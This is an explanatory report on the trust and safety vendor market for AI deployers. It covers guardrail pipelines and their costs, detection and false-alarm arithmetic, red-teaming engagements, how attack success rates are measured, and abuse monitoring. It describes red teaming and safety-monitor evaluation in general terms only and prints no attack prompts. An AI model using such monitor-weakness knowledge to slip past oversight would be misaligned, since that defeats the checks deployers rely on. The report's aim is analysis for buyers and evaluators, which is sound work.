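# Commercial trust and safety vendors and how they shape AI safety practice

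## What trust and safety vendors sell, and to whom

Trust and safety is the work of preventing, finding and responding to harmful use of an online service or AI system. The harms range from spam and fraud to images of child sexual abuse. Since chatbots reached the public, they also include chatbot answers that encourage self-harm or help someone plan a crime. Companies do some of this work with their own staff and buy the rest from vendors, which are outside companies that sell labour, software or advice.

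The phrase "trust and safety" comes from online commerce. *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a primer from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), dates it to between 1999 and 2010 and gives eBay as an early user. "Trust" meant users' trust in one another and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping users from harm. The first teams dealt mostly with scams, phishing, spam and malware. Social media then brought far more user content, and the teams began to write the rules as well as enforce them.

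AI has added some terms to trust and safety. A deployer is a company that offers an AI system to users, whether or not it trained the model. A bank that runs a customer assistant on a rented model is a deployer, and so is OpenAI when it offers ChatGPT. Before launch, a deployer may pay for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave to find its faults early. Red teaming can also continue after launch. A guardrail is software outside the model that blocks, flags or changes inputs and outputs while the system is running. Abuse monitoring means watching accounts and conversations over a longer period for signs of misuse, and acting on them.

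What a company can do without its vendors is its in-house capacity: the staff, knowledge, tools and authority to set safety rules, find failures, fix them and check its suppliers. It helps to break this into parts, because a company can keep some and lose others:

- Writing rules, in enough detail that a reviewer or a filter can apply them.
- Reading incidents, which means looking at real failures and complaints and working out what caused them.
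- Changing the product when the cause lies in its design.
- Deciding on launch, including the power to delay or refuse one.
- Checking suppliers, or knowing whether the filter or test that the company paid for actually works.

Even companies that sell outsourcing tell clients to keep some trust and safety work in-house. Penbrothers, an outsourcing firm, says a client must manage policy development, legal oversight, coordination with product and engineering teams, and high-risk escalations internally, but it doesn't list checking the outsourcer's work. The advice is more believable because it goes somewhat against the firm's interest in selling more, though an outsourcer also has reasons to leave the riskiest decisions to someone else.

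Platforms tend to divide moderation work by volume and sensitivity. TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* describes the usual arrangement. Steady, high-volume review under settled procedures goes to vendors whose staff work off-site. The platform takes no part in hiring these reviewers, and the vendor supervises their daily work. Work whose rules are still changing suits contractors who spend six or twelve months inside the company. Employees take the rare and serious cases, including those that may involve the police, partly because an outside reviewer may be able to judge a single reported message but may not be allowed to see enough of the inbox to investigate a suspected child abuser.

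### Identification, tooling and expertise

Lucas Wright, a communication researcher at Cornell University, sorts vendors' services into identification, tooling and expertise. *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* (Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus, 2025) sets out this scheme.

Identification means deciding whether each item breaks the rules, which people or software can do. For example, ZeroDrift recently launched a service that checks messages written by AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by sending e-mail) against a company's policies (Gillin, 2026, *ZeroDrift launches service to check agent-generated messages against company policies*).

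Tooling is software that the client's own staff use, such as case files, review screens, managers' dashboards and drag-and-drop editors for new rules. In AI, Promptfoo offers an open-source command-line tool and code library that developers use to test applications that run on language models. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI would use Promptfoo to add automated red teaming to its Frontier platform.

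Vendors sell expertise, from help with a first set of policies to research on how terrorist groups use a platform. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a current AI example, "policy vulnerability testing", in which the company's safeguards team works with external experts to probe its models on particular policy topics.

Many vendors sell two or all three of these, but the distinction matters because each leaves the client with different work to do. A client that buys identification hands over individual decisions but can still check a sample of them for quality. A client that buys expertise receives advice, which is of little use unless someone on its staff can act on it. When a client buys tooling, its staff still make the decisions, but within a workflow that someone else designed. Shulruff and colleagues point out that software for handling user appeals or generating reports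 to regulators becomes a foundation for the rest of the operation. Replacing it later can be too expensive and risks breaking whatever depends on it.

### How the market formed

Companies first bought labour. In the 2000s, users of the largest platforms posted more material, from more countries and in more languages, than the platforms' staff could handle. The platforms moved much of their human review to business process outsourcing companies (BPOs), contractors that supply reviewers in large numbers. A platform could only hand over work that it had turned into a procedure. According to Shulruff and colleagues, who draw on interviews with people in and around the field, spam and pornography were early candidates for outsourcing, joined by copyright violations and child sexual abuse material by the mid-2000s, and by terrorism and extremism by the mid-2010s.

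Around then a group of start-ups began to sell automated detection. Former employees of the big platforms founded many of these start-ups, which offered other companies roughly what the platforms had built for themselves. The business was hard because each customer wanted a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) tuned to its own rules and formats, which was expensive, and customers' budgets were small. Most of the start-ups that survived became part of a platform or a later vendor.

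The vendors that appeared after about 2018, and especially after 2021, sell suites that run the whole workflow, with a place to write rules, a screen on which reviewers apply them, and a dashboard that turns the results into reports. Large language models helped these vendors because they can apply a new rule from a plain-language description, while older classifiers needed a large set of examples for each policy. New online safety laws, above all the European Union's Digital Services Act, also helped by obliging platforms to offer appeals and report on their decisions. But founders told Wright that, by mid-2025, the Act had brought fewer customers than many people expected, because smaller platforms mostly wanted the right paperwork on time and hired consultants or accountants to get it. Vendors still gain from stricter rules, as Shulruff and colleagues note, so they have a stake in what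 they say about regulation.

Layoffs at large platforms in 2022 and 2023 sent experienced staff to vendors and young companies, and they took their former employers' methods with them. One professional in the interviews spoke of "indoctrinated ways" spreading from a few early companies to the rest. If that is right, a small platform that buys a vendor's suite today is partly getting practices developed at a handful of much larger companies with different problems.

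The AI guardrail and red-teaming firms that multiplied after 2022 have somewhat different origins. Many of them sell to security departments and compare their products with security software. *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, from the technology research firm Forrester, gives the commercial reasoning: existing security tools could not deal with prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions), tampering with models, or data leaks from AI systems. The industry that now sells "AI safety" to deployers therefore grew out of at least two fields, content moderation and cybersecurity. Moderators check whether a piece of material breaks a rule, while security teams check whether an attacker got through. Neither check is well suited to a chatbot that slowly encourages a lonely user's delusions, since there may be no attacker and no single message that breaks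 a rule.

### The suppliers

Bernard (2023) mapped the moderation side of the market in *The Evolving Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, after attending TrustCon, the profession's annual convention. Several of the vendors below come from that map, and the AI firms are later additions.

| Type of supplier | Examples | What the buyer mainly gets |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing firms | TaskUs, Teleperformance, Wipro | Human reviewers in large numbers, with their training and management |
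| Moderation software firms | ActiveFence, Checkstep, Cinder, Hive | Workflow suites, or classifiers alone |
| AI security firms | Lakera, Mindgard, Promptfoo | Guardrails and automated red teaming |
| Cloud, platform and model providers | Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Red Hat | Filters and safety tools alongside the model or platform |
| Data-labelling firms | Scale AI, Appen | People who grade model answers, and who also try to provoke bad ones |
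| Consultancies | PwC, Tremau, Cadence Consulting | Policies, compliance work and advice on suppliers |

Outsourcing firms are probably the largest group by headcount. One attendee at TrustCon estimated that they employ about 100,000 front-line moderators, and TSPA counts more than 100,000 trust and safety professionals of all kinds worldwide. If both figures are roughly right, most people in the field work for a contractor. TaskUs' *The Indispensable Role of BPOs in Trust and Safety* announces a book chapter by the company's own staff and repeats its argument that outsourcers do most of the work. TaskUs benefits if people believe this, and the two headcounts are loose estimates, so the claim is plausible but not established.

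These firms have been looking for work other than moderation. A TaskUs executive told Bernard that moderation revenue had been flat for some years while labelling for machine-learning models made up a growing share of the business. Teleperformance announced that it would leave content moderation after bad publicity about what its reviewers had to look at, then reversed the decision. *Trust and Safety Services PEAK Matrix® Assessment 2025*, by Everest Group, an analyst firm that rates outsourcers, reported that demand for traditional moderation had "matured" while demand for labelling and AI safety services rose.

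Labelling means attaching human judgements to examples, either to train a model or to evaluate it. Labelling vendors can easily expand into red teaming, because workers who can grade answers for harmfulness can also try to provoke harmful ones. Scale AI and Appen both became known for labelling and later sold red teaming too.

The software firms differ mostly in where each began. Bernard describes ActiveFence as an intelligence-gathering service that grew into a full moderation suite. Former Meta employees founded Cinder, and its selling point is that staff can reconfigure it without engineers when an adversary changes tactics. Checkstep, a British firm, emphasises regulation. Hive sells classifiers for a very wide range of content, typically through a moderation API, a hosted service that scores text, images or video on request. All of the suite vendors can argue that, unlike any single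 client, they see abuse across many platforms and can pool what they learn.

The AI security firms are younger, and much larger security companies have bought many of them. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, and Check Point bought Lakera, so a business may now get a guardrail as one feature of a broad security contract. Lakera's two products, according to TechRound, are Lakera Guard, a guardrail, and Lakera Red, a red-teaming service. This pairing is common, and it means that one company can both find a system's weaknesses and sell protection against them. Assessors, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR, are outside bodies that test or audit a system and report on it without also selling protection for it. Both of these have tested Anthropic's models.

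Some deployers don't buy a separate guardrail because their platform includes one. Amazon and Microsoft offer filters alongside the models they host. Red Hat, which sells software platforms to businesses, bought the testing firm Chatterbox Labs to add "native guardrail capabilities" to its own product, but promised to keep supporting partners who sell complementary security tools. Model makers also supply safety tools to other companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material and practical resources for developers.

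Consultancies sell advice on all of the above. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) argues that buyers now need a wider set of specialists: teams that attack AI systems as criminals would, pharmacologists and lawyers who can tell whether an answer is dangerous, and analysts who look for new kinds of misuse. In PwC's survey, 85% of US respondents agreed that new technologies and harms are appearing faster than organisations can respond. They may well be right, but PwC has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells help with responding.

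Counts of trust and safety vendors depend heavily on who is counting and what they include. The consultancy Duco found 222 companies serving platforms' trust and safety teams in 2024, of which about 62 were software companies with this as their core business. The *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a directory maintained by the AI security vendor Prompt Security, had 457 entries in a version dated October 2026, but it covers areas such as identity management for AI agents that most moderation staff would not recognise as their field. Because the two counts cover different kinds of companies, the difference between them does not measure growth.

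Monetary estimates need even more care. *Trust & Safety for Investors* (Bernard, 2024) examined who had paid for the main market reports. The British government commissioned annual studies of the country's "safety tech" sector while trying to build that sector up. Paladin Capital Group, a venture capital firm already invested in the field, hired the same consultants for a US version and then an international one. A philanthropic fund whose backers included Google and Discord paid for Duco's report, which was meant to persuade investors. Duco published its spreadsheet, so readers can change the assumptions. However, its experts disagreed on how much of the growth in software spending would go to vendors rather than in-house teams, and any forecast of vendors' revenue depends on that split.

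### The buyers

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have the most in-house capacity of any buyers. They have safety researchers, engineers and full access to the model. They are short of rare knowledge, such as how a particular extremist movement talks, and of testers who had no part in building the system. They also need more human labour than any lab wants to employ directly. Large technology companies in general keep more trust and safety work in-house, which Duco's report listed as a risk for anyone investing in vendors.

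Consumer apps, such as social networks, dating services, games and companion chatbots, usually know what their problems are but lack the engineers to deal with them. Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web Annex 2* (2023) describes how companies typically build safety tools piecemeal, in response to complaints. Shulruff and colleagues report that before the early 2020s, young platforms often built no such tools until they reached a target for growth or revenue. Now they can rent them, which looks like a real gain in safety for companies that would otherwise have none. The benefit is less clear for a mid-sized company that could have built its own, because a bought product is faster to set up but fits the company's rules less well, adds another thing that can break, and may send users' data to a third party. As an indication of such clients' size, the French firm Tremau told Bernard that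 the companies using its software had between 60 and 100 moderators.

Vendors also sell to ordinary businesses, such as insurers, retailers and hospitals, that have started to use AI agents or customer-facing chatbots. Most of these businesses have never run a platform or had a trust and safety team. Everest Group's *The Evolution of AI Safety Services in Trust and Safety (T&S)*, the public summary of a $1,099 report, attributes rising demand partly to businesses moving from pilots to full use and partly to governance requirements at the procurement stage. Red Hat pitches its new tools at "enterprise risk and compliance teams". The person who chooses the guardrail is therefore likely to be a security or compliance officer, who may be good at buying software but have no experience of how people misuse conversational systems.

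Such a business may start with only one of the five parts of in-house capacity, the power to decide on launch. It most needs the ability to check suppliers, but this is also the part it is least equipped to handle, and the available buying guides do not help much. Mindgard, a red-teaming firm, publishes a list of recommended AI security companies and ranks itself first. TSPA's *Vendor Directory* is more impartial. The association asks for a record of work with clients, proper customer support and a finished product, and it excludes firms that act mainly as data brokers. However, its criteria do not cover how often a product catches harm or raises a false alarm, and TSPA states that a listing is not an endorsement. The vendors whom Bernard met in 2023 insisted that their clients would always need in-house trust and safety teams, but they were talking about platforms that already had such teams.

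## How guardrails, red teaming and abuse monitoring work as products

A buyer checking a guardrail has to know what the software does with each message and which numbers measure how well it works. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on a rented model, and a user asks how many sleeping tablets would be dangerous. The user may be a parent who has just found a child with an open packet, or may be thinking of suicide, and the question alone doesn't show which.

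### One message through a guarded chatbot

*How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, describes a typical sequence. The user's message first goes to an input filter, which saves time by checking it against all of the client's policies at once. These might cover violent content, banned topics and personal details. If the message fails any check, the user gets a refusal that the client wrote in advance. Otherwise the model writes an answer, which an output filter also checks. This filter can pass the answer unchanged, replace it with the standard refusal, or mask part of it, such as a phone number.

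The input filter can stop a bad request before the client pays for an answer. The output filter can check whether the model produced anything harmful, and often it didn't, because models are also trained to refuse. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), therefore separates the share of attacks that get past the guardrail from the share that get past both the guardrail and the model. Buyers need to know which figure a vendor is quoting, because a guardrail adds little if it mostly stops requests that the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found some of this overlap in all seven filters it tested.

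The system can also log the exchange or send it to a person for review, which nearly always happens afterwards because nobody can read a conversation while the user waits. For the question about tablets, blocking is probably the worst option, because both the parent and the suicidal user need help quickly. A careful client might have the chatbot give an emergency number and queue the conversation for review. The guardrail vendor can supply this setting, but someone at the pharmacy has to decide that self-harm should be handled differently from, say, abusive language.

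### What each kind of filter costs

The simplest filters are lists of forbidden words and patterns, such as the format of a bank card number. They add almost no delay, and AWS doesn't charge for them, according to its European price list, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*. They work well for anything with a fixed form but poorly for questions like the one about tablets, where very different people can use the same words.

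Small classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and give each new message a score, usually between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is not given the written policy and has to infer it from the examples. AWS's European price for its main text filter is about €0.26 per 1,000 units of up to 1,000 characters. Checking a million short messages once costs about €260, and checking the answers or adding a second policy costs extra. Prices can change fast. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut for this kind of filter, to $0.15 per 1,000 units.

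A client can also give a large language model a written policy and ask it whether a message breaks the rules. This makes the rules easier to change but takes longer, because the model has to read the policy along with the message and often writes out its reasoning before it answers. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) timed filters of both kinds. Almost all the specialised classifiers took less than half a second per message, and only one general-purpose model was that fast. Cost depended more on how the client ran the filter. Checking 1,000 answers cost $0.95 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and about $0.11 with one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A leading small classifier cost about $0.09 when it handled one message at a time and about $0.01 in batches.

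OpenAI combines the two methods. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out anything that might be relevant, and a larger model then checks only those items against the full policy. Sometimes the larger model runs after the user has seen the answer, which avoids delaying the answer but means OpenAI can only step in afterward. In some recent launches, this safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the newer model that reads the policy.

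### Detection, false alarms and precision

Three ratios describe how well a filter sorts messages:

- Detection rate = harmful messages flagged ÷ all harmful messages
- False positive rate = harmless messages flagged ÷ all harmless messages
- Precision = harmful messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged

The threshold is the score above which the filter flags a message. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but also lets more harm through.

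Precision depends on the traffic as well as the filter. If π is the share of messages that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f).

When harmful messages are rare, most flags fall on harmless ones, even if the false positive rate f is small. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The table compares two filters that both catch 95% of the harmful messages.

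| Per day | False positive rate of 2% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 19,980 | 999 |
| Total flags | 20,930 | 1,949 |
| Precision | about 4.5% | about 49% |
| Eight-hour review shifts, at 1,500 items a shift | 14 | 1.3 |
| Eight-hour review shifts, at two minutes an item | 87 | 8 |

About 19 of every 20 alarms from the first filter are false, even though it catches 95% of harmful messages and flags only 2% of harmless ones. False alarms are also a problem when harm is more common than one message in a thousand. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) works through a case in which 8% of queries are malicious, and only 44% of the flagged queries are. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as detectors of subtle manipulation and found that precision had already collapsed when 5% of the items were manipulative.

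The figure of 1,500 items a shift comes from the University of Queensland (2025), whose researcher interviewed content moderators in India. At that pace, moderators had 15 to 20 seconds per item, hardly enough to read a long conversation with a chatbot. If each item took two minutes, seven-day coverage by reviewers who work five days a week would require about 122 people for the first filter and 12 for the second. The difference in wages could easily be much larger than the price of either filter, so a buyer who compares filters mainly on price may miss the larger cost.

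The table assumes that the second filter is simply better, but a client that has already bought the first can only raise its threshold. How much detection this loses varies a lot between products. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) set each of several models to flag at most 5% of safe items. One model that had nearly matched the best model at its normal setting then caught fewer than half of the harmful requests. Its scores clustered close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold made it miss real violations as well as reducing false alarms. Even the 5% limit is lenient, since it would allow 49,950 false alarms a day in the worked example.

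A second check helps more. If a slower model reviews the 20,930 flags from the first filter, keeping 95% of the true ones and wrongly keeping 5% of the false ones, about 1,900 flags remain and precision rises to about 47%. The slower model reads only 2% of the traffic, but overall detection falls from 95% to about 90%. This is the arithmetic behind OpenAI's two-stage arrangement, though it is optimistic because it assumes the second model won't make the same mistakes as the first on harmless messages. Both may well flag a nurse's question about overdoses.

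The false positive rate also depends on the users. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless messages from one collection of chatbot conversations flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those from another. In the worked example, a rise from 1% to 2% would add 9,990 false alarms a day with no change to the product. Ovalle and colleagues therefore advise clients to set the threshold on a labelled sample of their own conversations. A business new to this work may not have people who can label them.

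### A red-teaming engagement from scope to retest

Unlike a guardrail, which runs all the time, a red-teaming engagement is a project with a beginning and an end. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the process in detail. Ofcom interviewed experts and firms and joined some exercises. It then devised a fictional exercise in which a social media service used mostly by children tests a new chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders, and estimated that the work would take 12 people and 143 person-days.

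The parties first decide which harms to test for, which version of the product to test, and which users to imitate. They also need a definition of each harm, with examples of what does and doesn't count. In some engagements the team looks for anything surprising, but Ofcom's example is targeted, so the team can say in advance what would count as a failure.

The rules cover what testers may do and who may see the results. In Britain it is a crime to make child sexual abuse material even for a test, so nobody can test for it directly. The team also needs a plan to protect its members from distressing output. Some model developers forbid outside testing and suspend the accounts of people who try it, so a vendor testing a chatbot built on a rented model may need the developer's consent as well as the client's. Ofcom also advises setting a safety threshold, a result above which the model counts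 as unsafe. It makes sense to set it before testing starts, because a team that has seen the results can too easily choose a limit that keeps the launch on schedule.

The next step is to write the test set. In Ofcom's example, specialists write prompts for several imagined users, including a child who comes across the subject by accident and one who is already ill. A language model then produces variations until there are 10,000 prompts. Human experts cost more but can follow up when something odd happens. For one exercise, experts working with the vendor ActiveFence wrote more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages, and native speakers adapted them to local forms of abuse. For GPT-4, OpenAI reportedly paid 50 specialists about $100 an hour for 10 to 40 hours each, which implies a total of $50,000 to $200,000.

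Automated products such as Promptfoo make part of this project routine. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, it promised reports that document the testing and track changes over time. Automation makes frequent testing much cheaper, but the client still has to decide what the system must never do.

The team then runs the prompts and scores the answers, using people, classifiers or both. The usual summary is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced the forbidden behaviour. Scoring answers only as "safe" or "unsafe" can hide useful detail. ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates a proper refusal from an answer that was harmless only because the model didn't understand the question. The distinction matters because a more capable successor might understand it. Human scorers also tire, and one person told Ofcom that scorers often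 reach saturation after about 20 hours.

A good report breaks the results down by type of harm and type of attempt, and it goes to someone who can delay the launch. In Ofcom's example, management adds new filters and holds the chatbot back until they work. But experts told Ofcom that some real companies skip the fixes because they are eager to launch. Running the attacks takes only 55 of the 143 days, and the estimate leaves out the cost of fixing anything.

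The retest should include the prompts that worked before, to check the repair, and new ones, to see whether it covers more than those prompts. Ofcom recommends testing again after every major change. It cites an exercise by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard found that chatbots from OpenAI and Google were still producing false narratives at the same rate five months after the companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards.

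### What moves an attack success rate

An attack success rate looks like a property of the system under test, but it depends heavily on choices that the testers make.

The number of tries may matter most. If a prompt has a probability p of producing a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, that is 1% for a single try, 39% for 50 tries and 98% for 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that had reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack had 392 answers per prompt to choose from, and the second had one. A single try may be the right model for an ordinary user who asks once, and hundreds may be right for a determined attacker. Readers need to know the number of tries to tell which of these a reported success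 rate describes.

The choice of prompts also affects the attack success rate. In another study, Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful questions about politics and judged that answering would clearly break the model provider's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that answers such questions gets a high attack success rate even though it is behaving as intended. The scope of a test can also leave out real dangers. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix a failure that appears only after more than 20 exchanges, because few people use a chatbot that way. That assumption is reasonable for a bank's assistant but not for a companion app, whose users may talk to it for hours.

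Then there is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. A judge has a detection rate and a false positive rate of its own, so on average

measured success rate = (judge's detection rate × true rate) + (judge's false positive rate × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 95% of those but wrongly counts 5% of the failed attacks as successes. The measured success rate will be about 5.9%. Most of that comes from the judge's errors, and their share grows as the system gets safer.

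In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical answers to eight automated judges. On the same 520 answers from one of Meta's Llama models, one judge reported an attack success rate of 1.9%, another reported 7.7%, and a human annotator reported 5.0%. The two judges also disagreed about whether this model or an older one was easier to attack. Some of the gap came from different definitions of harm, since one judge had no category for misinformation, and some came from errors, such as flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Changing the cutoff on another judge's five-point scale moved its result from 4.6% to 1.3%. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point, but the spread between judges doesn't depend on them.

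A client can still learn a lot from the failures a red team finds, whatever percentage of its attacks succeed. The client can also fairly compare the percentages before and after a change if the prompts, number of tries and judge stay the same, but it usually isn't fair to compare percentages from different vendors.

### Abuse monitoring

Most filters check a single message or a short exchange, while abuse monitoring tracks the account behind it, sometimes for months. Typical signals are repeated flags, a sudden jump in volume, several accounts that share a device or payment card, and the return of a banned user. Which companies can see these signals depends on how the service is set up. A model maker that rents its model to the pharmacy may see all of the pharmacy's traffic as coming from one customer, in which case only the pharmacy can connect messages to individual users.

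Counting flags can penalize harmless users, because the formula for repeated tries applies to them too. With a 2% false positive rate, someone who sends 40 harmless messages in a day has about a 55% chance of at least one false flag. Over 1,000 messages, they would get about 20. A rule that suspends people after three flags would mostly punish heavy users, along with nurses, novelists and others whose work involves dark subjects. Monitoring systems therefore need to account for how much a person uses the service and how serious each flag is.

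Flagged accounts then go into a review queue. Ovalle and colleagues suggest ranking conversations by their highest score in any category, or setting different thresholds and responses for different harms, so that reviewers see a possible suicide before they see insults. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot, a language model read each sampled session four times. If any reading raised a concern that the ordinary safety classifier had missed, two psychologists examined the session, and a third settled disagreements. Few of the vendors' clients could afford to review all their traffic this way, but it may be practical for a sample or for the most dangerous category.

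The first reviewer can dismiss the flag, warn the user, restrict or suspend the account, or escalate the case to someone with more knowledge or authority. Stream, which sells moderation software, advises clients to track the escalation rate, because a high rate can mean confusing cases or poorly trained reviewers. A very low rate may also be a bad sign if reviewers are under pressure to clear the queue. The client also needs employees on call for escalated cases, including at night if the service runs then.

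Companies usually ban users for serious or repeated abuse. They need an appeals process because some bans will be wrong, and some check on new accounts because banned users come back. A few cases also go to the authorities. US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Companies have more discretion over whether to report threats of violence. The vendor may see the evidence first, but the client generally decides whether to report it, so the two have to agree in the contract who at the client will respond and how quickly.

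### What a contract can measure

A contract can easily specify a service's uptime, response time and price. For human review, TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* says response time is usually expressed as a target and the percentage of cases that exceed it. Checkstep recommends combining the costs of software, reviewers' time and other tools into one cost per 1,000 items. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses the term "operational metrics" for similar measures, such as counts of posts, blocks and appeals. It separates these from evaluation metrics, which need a person to judge whether each decision was right.

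The most practical evaluation metric is agreement with the client's own labels. The client's staff label a sample of messages, and the contract sets how often the vendor must match those labels. The result can only be as good as the labels. Ovalle and colleagues used a panel of language models to produce the labels for their own filter. Those labels matched the majority view of three people on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. A vendor and a client could easily spend months arguing over differences of that size.

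Plain accuracy is a bad target when harm is rare. In the worked example, a filter that never flags anything classifies 99.9% of messages correctly. Human review has the same problem. NRI Affairs published an account of research in India in which moderators had to reach at least 95% accuracy. A reviewer who dismissed all 20,930 of the first filter's flags would be right 95.5% of the time, meeting that target without catching any harmful messages. A contract can avoid this by scoring harmful and harmless items separately, or by planting known harmful items in the queue.

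Missed harm is much harder to measure, because nobody reviews the messages the filter passes. The first filter misses 50 harmful messages a day among the 979,070 it doesn't flag, so a client would have to read about 19,600 unflagged messages to expect to find one. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians checked a random sample of 600 conversations. By a standard rule, if such a check finds nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/600, or 0.5%. That limit is useful where harm is fairly common, but it is too loose for the worked example, where 0.5% would be 5,000 messages a day, five times the total number of harmful messages.

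The term "miss rate" is also ambiguous. It can mean the share of passed items that were toxic or the share of toxic items that were passed, which is usually far larger. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used the first meaning. It checked 4,800 conversations that its system had passed as non-toxic, found four toxic ones, and called the result a false-negative rate of 0.083%. A vendor could truthfully report either figure, and for the filter in the worked example they are about 0.005% and 5%.

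Outcomes for users are even harder to measure. Neither the pharmacy nor its vendor is likely to learn what happened to the person who asked about sleeping tablets, and a harm that the policy doesn't name won't appear in any of these figures. Even a careful test goes out of date. AWS, for example, updates the models behind its filters automatically and recommends that clients keep testing them. If a contract relies on one acceptance test at signing, the client may be using a filter it has never checked a few months later.

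## What economic theory predicts about bought safety

The pharmacy chain can hold its guardrail vendor to a response time, but it will struggle to find out how many dangerous conversations the filter let through. Economists have studied purchases like this for decades, mostly with used cars, building work and prisons in mind. Some of their models imply that a company that buys safety work will get less protection than it pays for, while others imply that it will get more than it could have produced itself. Which prediction applies depends on the buyer, the contract and the harm, so the models' assumptions matter as much as their conclusions.

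### Quality the buyer cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) considers a used-car market in which owners know how good their cars are and buyers know only the average. In the paper's numerical example, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only people whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer, so nobody will pay p, and because this is true at every price, no cars are sold.

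The same numbers can apply to filters. Suppose that screening 1,000 messages costs vendors anywhere from $0 to $2, that quality rises in line with cost, and that clients value the screening at one and a half times its cost. At a price of $1, only vendors with costs below $1 can sell. Their screening costs $0.50 on average and is worth $0.75 to clients, who therefore won't pay $1. At $0.75, more of the better vendors drop out and the average value falls to about $0.56, and the process repeats at each lower price.

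The guardrail market has not disappeared, so Akerlof's milder claim fits it better than this extreme result. When buyers judge each seller by the market average, sellers as a group get most of the reward for good quality, and average quality tends to fall. A vendor that spends a year improving its detection of suicidal messages in Tamil will earn little from the work if clients can't tell its filter from a rival's.

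The argument assumes that sellers know more than buyers, which is not always true here. A filter's error rates change with the client's users, so the vendor may not know how well its product will work at the pharmacy either. Akerlof shows that trade goes ahead when both sides have the same estimate of each item's quality. The market can therefore survive when vendor and buyer are equally uninformed, though a vendor won't earn more for quality that neither can detect. The argument also assumes that buyers want quality. The deployer buys the filter, but chatbot users suffer much of the harm from a bad one, and a deployer that mainly wants something to show an insurer may be content with a cheap one.

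Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, with wine, whose quality they learn by drinking it. Buyers of a credence good often cannot judge its quality before or after buying it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define a credence good as one where the seller knows better than the customer what quality the customer needs. A car owner, for example, learns what they have bought but may not know whether the engine needed the new part.

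*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes three ways a seller of such goods can cheat, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI safety. In underprovision, a vendor might sell a companion app a filter built to catch insults when the app needs broader protection. In overprovision, it might sell a bank a second model to reread harmless questions about opening hours. In overcharging, it might bill for human review that a program carried out.

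Prices alone can keep sellers honest under fairly demanding conditions. Customers must have similar problems and place similar values on a solution, and both sides must stick to the recommended service and the posted price. It is then enough to have either liability, which means the seller cannot supply a cheap service to someone who needs an expensive one, or verifiability, which means the seller cannot supply the cheap service and bill for the expensive one. Verifiability works because prices settle where the seller earns the same margin on both services and so has no reason to favor one over the other.

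Guardrail clients can verify part of what they buy by checking logs to see which filter ran. Liability is harder to enforce when clients can rarely find the harm that a filter missed. Deployers' needs also vary widely, so the condition that customers have similar needs probably fails too.

The field evidence of cheating is strong, though it comes from other trades. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report an experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In the United States, doctors who bought their own MRI scanners, and could bill for using them, ordered many more scans. A vendor that sells both red teaming and guardrails is in a similar position to those doctors. This is only an analogy, and a large company can get a second opinion more easily than a patient can. But it suggests that the vendor might exaggerate a client's weaknesses,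 at least until the client has bought the guardrail.

### Effort follows what the contract measures

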